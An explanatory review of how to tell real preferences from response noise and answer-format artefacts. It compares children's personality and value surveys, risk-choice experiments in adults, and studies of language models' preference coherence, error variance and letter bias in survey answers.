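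Their main concern was acquiescence, the tendency to agree or disagree with statements regardless of content. To measure it, they picked 16 pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". Someone who answers by content should average about 3 across such a pair, so a person who gives both items a 4 is agreeing too readily. They averaged each person's answers to all 32 items to get an acquiescence score, subtracted that score from each of the person's 44 answers, and divided the results by the standard deviation of the 32. This corrects for a habit of agreeing much as order averaging corrects for a habit of picking A, except that it estimates the habit separately for each respondent.

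Younger children differed more from one another in how readily they agreed with items, though they were no more inclined to agree on average. The variance of the acquiescence scores was 0.14 at age 10 and 0.07 at age 20. These differences push every correlation between items upwards, because a child who agrees with everything scores high on both items of any pair. As a result, items that should correlate negatively show a weaker negative correlation.

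The share of the apparent development that was due to acquiescence depends on the measure. In the uncorrected data, a factor analysis of the 10-year-olds' answers did not recover the Big Five. Only 34 of the 44 items were most strongly associated with their intended trait, and the conscientiousness and neuroticism items formed two mixed factors, one of positively worded items and one of negatively worded ones. After the correction, 43 items matched their intended trait, compared with 44 at age 20. By this count, acquiescence explains nine tenths of the difference between children and adults.

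Acquiescence explains none of the growth in coherence within a trait. Soto and colleagues measured this coherence as the average correlation between items on the same scale. After they corrected for acquiescence, it rose from 0.23 at age 10 to 0.36 at age 20, with most of the increase before age 14. The uncorrected values were 0.01 or 0.02 higher, and the difference tended to be larger in younger children, so acquiescence had made the growth look slightly smaller.

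Differentiation, or how distinct the five traits are, falls in between. With the correction for acquiescence, the average correlation between scales dropped from 0.30 at age 10 to 0.18 at age 20. Without it, the correlations were 0.02 to 0.06 higher, and the gap shrank steadily with age. If the gap was 0.06 at age 10 and 0.02 at age 20, acquiescence accounts for about a quarter of the apparent gain in differentiation.

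### Is the rest noise?

The correction removes a consistent habit, not random errors, and random errors could have produced the whole rise in coherence. If two items have the same loading and the same error variance, their correlation is

loading² × trait variance / (loading² × trait variance + error variance)

All else being equal, an error variance 1.9 times as large at age 10 as at age 20 would be enough to reduce 0.36 to 0.23. We can't rule this out from the average alone, but the separate traits are more informative.

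| Trait | Reliability of the scale, age 10 → 20 | Gain in coherence (male / female) | Fall in correlation with other traits (male / female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 → 0.87 | 0.28 / 0.26 | not significant |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 → 0.78 | not significant | 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.73 → 0.82 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.12 |
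| Openness | 0.57 → 0.75 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.06 |

If 10-year-olds simply made 1.9 times as much error on every item, the reliability of extraversion at that age would be about 0.78 and that of agreeableness about 0.65. The actual figures were 0.64 and 0.76. Extraversion was far less coherent than general noise would make it, and agreeableness more so. The German sample has a similar unevenness: the children's scales were less reliable than the adults' for extraversion and neuroticism but more reliable for the other three traits. (For openness, acquiescence may be the reason, as none of the four German items has reversed wording.)

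The gain in differentiation is even harder to attribute to noise. Noise weakens the correlations between scales, so it should make traits look more distinct, but the 10-year-olds' traits were less distinct. When Soto and colleagues corrected the correlations for this weakening, the age trend became stronger.

A more systematic bias could still affect the answers. Parents and teachers expect children to be both kind and tidy, and a child might answer questions about either by asking "am I good?" That would make the answers consistent within agreeableness and within conscientiousness, however error-prone the child was, and would also make the two traits overlap. At age 10, the traits shared about eight times as much variance as at age 20. The researchers expected this pattern and interpret it as a real feature of how children understand themselves. They may well be right, but kindness and tidiness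 don't necessarily go together in a child's daily life just because the child has one idea of goodness.

The evidence for extraversion is stronger because some of it doesn't depend on children's answers. In American and Dutch studies that Soto and colleagues review, adults rated the children, and extraversion split into two components. Among 102 Swedish children, the internal consistency of parents' extraversion ratings rose substantially between early childhood and adolescence. Parents are unlikely to get that much better at answering questionnaires over those years, so extraversion probably does become more of a single trait with age.

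The researchers also tested limited vocabulary as a possible explanation. Thirteen psychology graduate students rated how hard each item would be for a typical 10-year-old, and their ratings agreed closely with those of three primary school teachers. Harder items were somewhat less coherent at both age 10 and age 20. If better comprehension drove the rise in coherence, the harder items should have gained more between those ages. The correlation between difficulty and gain was 0.14 for boys and 0.23 for girls, and neither was significant. With only 44 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant even in a one-tailed test, so comprehension may have played a modest part. It might matter more for a questionnaire with harder wording, since this one suits the reading level of an 11-year-old.

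All the study's participants chose to take the test, and children who seek out a personality questionnaire are probably better than average at answering one. That would make the measured age differences too small. The study also compares different people at different ages, so some of the differences could be due to generation rather than age.

### Puppets instead of questionnaires

The other way to deal with a child's difficulty in answering is to make answering easier. Measelle and colleagues (2005) interviewed children using two puppets that made opposite statements about themselves, and each child indicated which puppet was more like them. According to Soto and colleagues, children begin to give reliable and valid reports on the Big Five with this method between the ages of 5 and 7. The written questionnaire is probably too hard for children much younger than 11.

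With puppets, a child has much less to read and no rating scale to use. The child also can't agree with both puppets, which limits acquiescence, though the child could still favour whichever one spoke last. So we can conclude very little about a 6-year-old's personality from incoherent written answers.

The drawback is that children's results can no longer be compared directly with adults'. If children talk to puppets and adults fill in forms, a difference between their answers could come from the method. Soto and colleagues gave everyone the same questionnaire for this reason, and accepted that it might be harder for the youngest. Researchers who adapt a test to reduce task demands for small language models face the same trade-off.

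### Choosing between chips and juice

Personality questionnaires ask respondents to describe themselves, whereas *Utility Engineering* asked them to choose. The closest parallel among studies of children is a 2001 experiment, *GARP for Kids*, in which Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested whether children's choices are consistent enough to have come from a single ranking.

The researchers tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21). Each participant got 11 lists of three to seven bundles of chip bags and juice boxes, and circled the bundle they liked best on each list. They had at least 30 seconds per list and could then review all their choices. At the end, the researchers picked one list, let the participant change their choice on it, and gave them the snacks they had chosen. Children therefore had a reason to answer truthfully,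 and the task required no arithmetic.

The test of consistency is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which extends the ban on cycles to choices between bundles. Suppose a child takes 3 juices and 2 bags of chips from a list that also offers 2 juices and 4 bags. If more is better, the child must prefer the chosen bundle to 2 juices and 3 bags, which is less than what they turned down. On another list, the same child takes 2 juices and 3 bags although 4 juices and 2 bags were available. By the same reasoning, the child now prefers 2 juices and 3 bags to 3 juices and 2 bags, so no ranking in which more is better allows both choices.

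| Group | Average violations | Share with no violations | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The random choices in the table follow the proportions in which real participants picked each bundle. The efficiency index measures how serious the violations are, and a score of 1 means the respondent wasted nothing by being inconsistent.

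The number of violations halved between the ages of 7 and 11 and then hardly changed. Their severity hardly changed at any age, and the undergraduates' index was only 0.01 above the second graders'. The trend with age is therefore steeper when measured by the number of violations than by their severity. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally, since a harder test would produce more violations in every group.

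Some of the children's inconsistency looks like careless reporting. Second graders changed an average of 2.0 choices when they had the chance, compared with 0.75 for undergraduates, and second graders who made more changes ended up with fewer violations. Among the older participants, changes did not reduce violations. The researchers think these participants had no strong preference between the bundles. The published figures use the final choices, so they already leave out some slips.

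To test whether better reasoners chose more consistently, the researchers compared violations with mathematics scores for 37 of the sixth graders. Pupils with higher scores had slightly fewer violations, but the relationship was not significant. This is only weak evidence against a relationship, because the margin of error is wide. The results are compatible with a pupil who scores two standard deviations higher having anywhere from nearly three fewer violations to one more, when the average is only about two.

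The design also complicates comparisons with language models because every list showed the bundles in the same order, from the most juice to the least. A child who always circled the top line would pass with no violations, because always choosing the most juice is a perfectly consistent preference. Order averaging would have made the pattern look like indifference rather than perfect rationality. If younger children were more prone to this habit, the true difference between the age groups is larger than the table shows.

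The researchers originally planned to compare the children with economics faculty and graduate students. These participants knew the theory and wanted to avoid embarrassing violations, so most picked bundles at the extremes, which they knew would pass the test. Their choices were therefore coherent but revealed little about which snacks they wanted.

### Values in middle childhood

Studies of children's values use Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for friends and caring for all people, are compatible, while opposite ones, such as caring for all people and seeking power, conflict. In *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022) studied 4,615 children aged 6 to 12 from 12 countries and measured how well each child's priorities fit the circle. The children sorted 20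 captioned pictures into categories by how important each was in their lives. Each category held a fixed number of pictures, so a child couldn't rate everything as important.

The fit was best at ages 9 to 10 and worse at younger and older ages, although the researchers had expected it to improve with age. They found the same pattern when they followed 629 Polish children over three annual surveys. The rise up to that age agrees with *Middle childhood development in personal values*, a study in which the values of 298 children became better differentiated from about age 7 to age 10.

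The decline after age 10 is hard to explain by reporting skill, because 12-year-olds are surely no worse than 9-year-olds at sorting pictures, though they may be more bored by it. Children's priorities may really be changing as they approach adolescence. However, coherence here means agreement with the typical structure of the sample, so a 12-year-old with firm but unusual priorities would score poorly. The same child would still pass the cycle test in *Utility Engineering*.

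Daniel and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to check whether the structure was equivalent across age groups. This method places values on a map, with those that children rank similarly close together. Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, used the same method on 801 Polish children over three years and found that the circle of values stayed the same. But on average, conservation values, such as tradition and security, became less important to the children, and openness to change became more important.

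A stable map is evidence for something like configural invariance, but it contains no intercepts, so it can't show whether the children came to value tradition less or began to interpret the pictures of it differently.

### Is the test too strict?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that psychologists take failures of invariance too seriously, because such failures often come from simple arithmetic. Answer scales have end points, and when a group's average is close to one of them, the answers have little room to vary together. For example, if half of a group answers yes to one question and 95% to another, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.23, however well people understand both. In a group that splits evenly on both questions, it could reach 1. The loadings would differ between the groups even though everyone understood the questions in the same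 way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that researchers should care more about whether a measure relates to other variables as theory predicts.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers that bunch near the end of a scale. They also argue that the proposed alternative is circular, because comparing how a measure relates to other variables in two groups already assumes that the measure is comparable between them. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that relying narrowly on single tools is a mistake, but disagree that expected relationships should take priority over invariance tests. Welzel's side responds to both replies in *Against the Mainstream*, offering a mathematical proof that differences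 in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

The dispute is also about what a value score is. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the score is a sum of its parts, like a price index, and the parts needn't correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat value scores as formative, which makes differing correlations less worrying. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theory to support that choice.

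Researchers still disagree about whether comparing group averages requires measurement invariance. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that group comparisons can be valid without it, while Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, consider it essential. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate standard for comparing cultures.

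The critics' case is weaker for coherence. They are right that a failed test doesn't prove that one group misunderstood the questions. But if one group's answers correlate less because they bunch at the end of the scale, comparing the groups' coherence is misleading whether the cause is arithmetic or misunderstanding. The formative view doesn't help the critics either, because anyone who takes coherence as a sign of real values is assuming that something underlying the answers makes them correlate.

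### From age to model size

Invariance can fail between language models as it can between age groups, but the methods don't transfer easily. Soto and colleagues measured coherence as a correlation across people, such as the tendency of children who call themselves talkative to also call themselves outgoing. A single model can't provide such a correlation. Asking it the same questions many times doesn't help, because the differences between its answers are mostly sampling noise, not differences in a trait. Researchers would need many different models of each size. *Utility Engineering* covers a few dozen at most across all sizes, while the smallest age group in the American study had 1,754 children. *GARP for Kids* is a better guide because it tests for contradictions within each respondent's choices.

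Models are also less independent of one another than children are. Those in one family, such as Qwen2.5, share much of their training data and many of their developers' decisions, so a quirk of the family can appear at every size and look like several findings. Comparing sizes within a family avoids mistaking differences between developers for effects of size, but it leaves only a handful of models to compare. Each size is also a separate model, whereas researchers can follow the same child for years, as the Polish studies did. The nearest equivalent would be to test one model repeatedly during its training.

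The most serious difference is that developers train models on the answers. Few parents train their children to answer personality questionnaires, but developers routinely reward models for following the answer format and giving sensible replies, and some also shape how models talk about their own preferences. This training could create stable dispositions, or it could only teach models to give consistent answers. The economists who picked extreme bundles gave consistent answers because they knew the theory, and a large language model was presumably trained on textbooks that explain it.

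## Separating preferences from noise: risk choices in people, errors in models

Economists have the same problem when they measure attitudes to risk in adults. People are risk averse if they choose a safer gamble over a riskier one that pays more on average. Experiments with a representative German sample, Chilean high school graduates and trainee truck drivers all found that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that ability had little to do with attitudes to risk and mainly reduced mistakes. They tested this with two sets of choices in which mistakes would bias the result in opposite directions.

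### Two lists of gambles

Each test was a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, both with two equally likely payoffs. The safer gamble stayed the same throughout each list, paying 30 or 50 Danish crowns in list 1 (40 on average) and 25 or 45 in list 2 (35 on average). The riskier gamble paid either 5 crowns or a prize that grew from one choice to the next.

| Row | List 1: prize | List 1: average of riskier gamble | List 2: prize | List 2: average of riskier gamble |
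|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 32.5 | 40 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 37.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 42.5 | 55 | 30 |
| 4 | 90 | 47.5 | 60 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 52.5 | 65 | 35 |
| 6 | 110 | 57.5 | 70 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 120 | 62.5 | 75 | 40 |
| 8 | 140 | 72.5 | 95 | 50 |
| 9 | 170 | 87.5 | 135 | 70 |
| 10 | 220 | 112.5 | 215 | 110 |

The number of safe choices measures risk aversion. Someone who cares only about the average payoff makes two safe choices in list 1 and switches at row 3. In list 2, the gambles are equally good for this person in row 5, so they make up to five safe choices and switch by row 6.

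Now let the person lapse on a share L of the rows and toss a coin there. If k is the number of safe choices they would make without lapses, then

expected safe choices = (1 − L) × k + L × 5 = k + L × (5 − k)

Lapses therefore pull the count towards five, half of the list. With a lapse rate of 40%, a person who cares only about averages is expected to make 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 safe choices in list 1 and looks risk averse. In list 2 that person's expected count stays at five.

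Most people are somewhat risk averse. A standard formula gives an amount x the utility x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for more cautious people. Andersson and colleagues estimated an average γ of 0.25 for their participants. A person with this γ who never lapses makes 3 safe choices in list 1 and 6 in list 2. Someone with the same γ and a lapse rate of 40% makes 3.8 and 5.6 on average, and so looks more cautious in list 1 and bolder in list 2.

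If more able people make fewer errors but are otherwise like everyone else, ability should go with fewer safe choices in list 1 and more in list 2. If ability changed attitudes to risk and errors didn't matter, it would go with fewer safe choices in both lists or more in both.

### What the Danish participants chose

Denmark's statistics office invited a random sample of adults to take part online. Of those invited, 2,334 completed the first experiment in May 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second in June 2009. The researchers paid participants according to one randomly drawn row and measured cognitive ability with 20 puzzles about patterns of symbols. They excluded people who had picked the same side in all ten rows, which left 1,756 participants for list 1 and 1,142 for list 2. Including the excluded people made almost no difference to the results.

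The correlation between ability and safe choices was −0.073 in list 1 and +0.114 in list 2. Among the 905 people with usable answers to both lists, it was −0.120 and +0.084. These correlations are small, but their signs match the error explanation's prediction, and an effect of ability on risk attitudes alone would not reverse between lists. If the error explanation is right, the increase in safe choices from list 1 to list 2 should also be larger for people with higher ability. In the example above, the careful person makes three more safe choices in list 2, and the careless one only 1.8 more. Among participants, the increase did grow with ability.

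The reversal shows that errors can outweigh any real effect, but a smaller real effect could still exist. To look for one, Andersson and colleagues combined the lists and fitted a model with two parameters, γ for risk aversion and τ for noise:

P(safer gamble) = Φ( difference in expected utility / (τ × range of utilities in the pair) )

This resembles the utility model in *Utility Engineering*, with the advantage that the options are sums of money. A higher γ moves the row where a person switches, and a higher τ makes the switch less sharp, so the data can separate the two.

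When only γ could vary with ability, each extra puzzle solved was associated with a γ 0.008 lower, a result on the edge of significance. When τ could vary too, the difference shrank to 0.004 and was no longer significant, while noise clearly fell with ability. This is modest evidence on its own, because the standard error is 0.004 and the second estimate therefore doesn't rule out the first. But later work supports the conclusion. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 62 effects from 30 studies, found no credible association between ability and risk aversion. *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking* reports an experiment in which ability was associated with less noisy choices but was not systematically related to risk attitudes.

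Allowing for noise can also reveal a trend. Older participants chose more noisily, and once the model accounted for this, they turned out to be less risk averse than younger ones. The simpler model had shown no significant relationship with age. Correcting for lapses in language models would not necessarily flatten the curve of coherence against size, and could even make it steeper.

Error rates depend on the task as well as the person. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found that people's errors varied with the effort a choice required and with what was at stake. Ignoring inattention on a complex but common type of task biased the estimate of risk aversion by 50% for the median person. This is another reason to doubt that a lapse rate measured on easy catch items applies to harder questions.

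### A reversal test for coherence

A tendency can therefore seem to change with ability when only the error rate does. Researchers can check for this by adding a test in which errors bias the result the opposite way. *Utility Engineering* includes no such test, and random errors make small models look less coherent on all its main measures.

Pairs of paraphrases could test whether lapses explain the difference in coherence between small and large models. "You receive $500" and "Someone gives you $500" describe practically the same outcome, so a coherent respondent should choose each equally often when the answers are averaged over both orders. Lapses also push answers towards an even split. If small models differ from large ones only in their lapses, they should therefore look at least as coherent on these pairs. If large models came closer to an even split, lapses could not be the reason.

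### Does noise fall as models grow?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied noise in language models directly. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models each task about 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "incoherence". Incoherence in this sense is very different from a lack of value coherence. Suppose, for example, that a model writes the same piece of code many times, and each version either passes a test (1) or fails it (0).

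| | Passes in 20% of runs | Passes in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The better model is less noisy but far more "incoherent", because incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate. Variance also has a drawback as a measure of noise, since a model that always fails has zero variance.

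The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included MMLU, difficult science questions from GPQA, real programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions on safety topics such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Since models reason longer about harder questions, the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were more incoherent but about as accurate.

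*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that this comparison doesn't isolate a property of the models. A long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whether a person or a model is reasoning. A model may also reason longer in the runs where it is unsure.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their incoherence on MMLU fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. This happened because bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

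In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the paper's measure of incoherence and the conclusions drawn from it. Under this measure, a model with almost no error would count as highly incoherent if its remaining error was variance, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also notes that incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions in Google's Gemma 3 family, and that consistent failure can come from a lack of ability, which isn't evidence of what a model is inclined to do.

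In the comments under the post, the researchers' side accepted "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name but defended the finding on size, arguing that two of three settings showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those settings was the experiment with tiny models. The other was a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 entities, including animals, famous humans and companies, by intelligence or coherence. The evidence is mixed for language models answering questions.

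For the debate about values, the amount of variance matters more than its share of the error. The short A/B questions in *Utility Engineering* resemble easy exam questions, where variance fell fastest with model size. This slightly favours the view that less noise explains part of the coherence trend. But *Utility Engineering* repeated each question, which already limits the effect of noise. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias did not change.

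Consistency on hard tasks and consistency of preferences could also scale differently. A model that always answers an exam question correctly is also consistent, but most value questions have no right answer. They are hard when two outcomes are nearly equal in value, and more information does not necessarily make the choice easier. A larger model's answers might reflect more considerations on both sides and vary more, or its developers might have trained it to take the same side every time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by noting that they cannot define bias without a target answer. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the text of the answers varied, which may include differences in wording between answers that take the same position.

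### Several rankings instead of one

Some of what looks like noise may have a pattern. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more inhabitants and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings and both orders for each pair, and labelled the options with random letters instead of A and B.

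They then tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the answers. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time under such a ranking. Lapses at a constant rate can't break this rule, because they pull all three percentages towards 50% without changing their order. Nearly every model broke the rule on nearly every task by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

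The table gives the typical size of these violations beyond what chance would produce, and the number of rankings that Chawla and colleagues later found with their own model.

| Model | Excess violation, cities | Excess violation, moral dilemmas | Rankings, cities | Rankings, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.063 | 0.092 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.024 | 0.086 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
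| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.017 | 0.078 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.030 | 0.039 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.017 | 0.026 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0002 | 0.086 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The last row is the most informative, because Qwen 3.6 35B is almost perfectly orderly about cities but among the least orderly about moral dilemmas. Both tasks have the same format, so the cities work rather like catch items, and trouble with the format is unlikely to explain the model's moral inconsistency.

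However, the test assumes that all items are equally noisy. The utility model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances alone can break the rule. Suppose X, Y and Z have means of 1, 0 and −0.1, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. X then beats Y 99% of the time but beats Z only 71% of the time, even though the underlying ranking never changes. Such a model can't produce a cycle in the majority choices, but GPT-OSS 20B did. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

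A mix of consistent rankings can produce a cycle like this, as voting theorists have long known. Suppose a model uses the ranking X, Y, Z for a third of its answers, Y, Z, X for another third and Z, X, Y for the rest. Its answers will favor X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each by two to one.

Chawla and colleagues built this idea into a statistical model that allows up to five rankings:

P(i over j) = sum over rankings k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

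Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each ranking has its own lapse rate αₖ, the rate of random answers. The number of rankings in the table is an effective number that gives less weight to rankings with small shares.

Extra rankings always help a model fit the data it has seen. The researchers therefore withheld all answers about a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the remaining pairs and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the new model predicted the withheld answers at least as well as a single ranking did, whether or not the single ranking allowed for lapses. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

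The inconsistency has structure, but that structure doesn't always come from several sets of values. Cities have a true order by size, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This shows that confusion about a fact can look just like a divided opinion. On jokes, the method found more than one ranking in five of the seven models, but the extra rankings barely improved prediction. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, but those answers still broke the rule, so something other than multiple rankings must be the cause.

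The researchers also fitted the rankings to answers from all four wordings together, and some wordings asked the model to play a role, so some of the rankings may come from the wordings. The researchers acknowledge that errors on related items may also rise and fall together, which their method can't distinguish from multiple rankings. Asking for several comparisons within one conversation would help. If a model protects a child over a doctor and then keeps favouring the young in that conversation, but does the opposite in other conversations, it is more plausible that it switches between rankings.

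Until someone does this, it is risky to call the remaining inconsistency "noise". A model that picks an option 68% of the time could have frequent lapses, a mild preference, or two firm and opposite preferences, one expressed in 68% of its answers and the other in 32%. Catch items help test for lapses, because rankings that disagree about children and doctors should still agree that $500,000 is better than $10. If a model scores well on catch items but gives divided answers elsewhere, that would be evidence against lapses.

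A rise in coherence could then mean that larger models have fewer competing rankings, which would be a change in their preferences, not in their ability to report them. The Gemma models fit this idea, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has about two rankings of the moral dilemmas and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has one. But these models are from different generations, and the still larger Qwen 3.6 35B has nearly three rankings.

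## Census questions: a size trend produced by answer letters

In at least one case, a smooth trend with model size in language models' survey answers disappeared when researchers shuffled the answer options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether models answer surveys the way human populations do. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Many were base models, which developers have not trained further to follow instructions. A 2024 revision added newer models such as Llama 3.

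### Entropy rises with size

Each prompt gave the question and the lettered options and ended with "Answer:". The researchers took the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one, rather than sampling answers. This removes sampling noise, but it also hides problems with the format. If a model assigns only 2% of the probability to the letters combined and the rest to other tokens, the rescaling turns that 2% into a complete set of answer probabilities.

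To measure how evenly the answers were spread, the researchers used normalised entropy. For k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

With two options, an even split has an entropy of 1, a 90–10 split has 0.47, and a model that always gives the same answer has 0.

The entropy of human answers varies greatly between the census questions. Americans divide almost evenly on sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of the models' answers varied with the model but hardly with the question, and among base models it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size. A trend that is nearly the same for every question is suspicious, because knowledge and opinions ought to differ from question to question. Someone who didn't compare the questions might have concluded that larger models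 represent a more varied population.

### The pull of the letter A

The researchers suspected the answer letters were responsible. They defined A-bias as the probability that a model picks A, averaged over all orders of the options, minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. Suppose a model picks "male" with probability 0.9 when it is option A and 0.2 when it is option B. In the second order, option A is "female", and the model picks it with probability 0.8. Its average probability of picking A is therefore 0.85, and its A-bias is 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. Its average probability of picking "male" is only 0.55, although it seemed to have a firm answer in either order.

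A-bias alone can make entropy rise with size. The table shows three hypothetical models that have no preference between the two answers to a question and differ only in how strongly they are biased toward the letter A.

| Model | Probability of picking A | A-bias | Entropy in one order | Entropy after order averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1 |
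| Large | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1 |

The real models behaved much like this. All of them had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. When the researchers averaged over the answer orders, the trend disappeared, and the base models' entropy was close to 1 at every size and on almost every question.

In the main experiment, A was always the first option, so models might have favoured it for its position rather than its letter. The researchers shuffled letters and positions separately for several families of base models. Both affected the answers, but the letter usually had the larger effect, particularly in small models. The researchers guessed that models favour A because it often begins English sentences. "I" begins them even more often, and when the researchers replaced B with I, the small models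 favoured I.

Neutral labels such as R, S and N don't solve the problem. They made the letter bias somewhat less common, but models of every size relied more on the answer's position. The letter chosen most often also varies between models. In figures reviewed in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), LLaMA-30B most often chose A on a balanced set of exam questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo most often chose C.

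### Instruction-tuned models

The instruction-tuned models are evidence that averaging does not flatten every model's answers. Their A-bias was about as strong as that of the base models, yet after averaging, their entropy varied considerably between questions, so the content of the questions had some influence on their answers.

The models did not answer like Americans. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split across the answer options on only 6 of the 25 questions. Instruction tuning seemed to bring models above 70 billion parameters closer to the census, but it did not do so consistently for smaller models. One effect of size may therefore remain after the control, though the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

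### Why some groups seem to match

Santurkar and colleagues used survey answers in 2023 to work out whose opinions models reflect. They reported that base models were most aligned with Americans who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models reflected the over-65s and the widowed poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a simpler explanation: in these polls, the groups that seemed to match the models were the ones whose answers were closest to an even split. The over-65s were furthest from an even split among age groups, as were the widowed among marital-status groups.

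The researchers measured mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model splits 50–50 on a question with two options, its divergence is 0.007 bits from a group that splits 55–45 and 0.32 bits from a group that splits 80–20. The model looks far more like the first group, but it would give the same answers if it had read nothing written by either group. When a model splits evenly like this, ranking groups by their divergence mostly ranks them by how divided they are.

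### No opinion, or a hidden one?

Averaging over answer orders cancels a bias toward particular letters, but it cannot always recover the model's underlying opinion. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and that labeling an option A multiplies its odds by some factor.

| Factor for standing under A | Picks X when X is A | Picks X when X is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
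| 2 | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 97% | 23% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 51% |

In the last row, the preference is as strong as in the first but barely shows in the answers. A near-even split can therefore mean either that a model has no opinion or that answering by letter hides its opinion.

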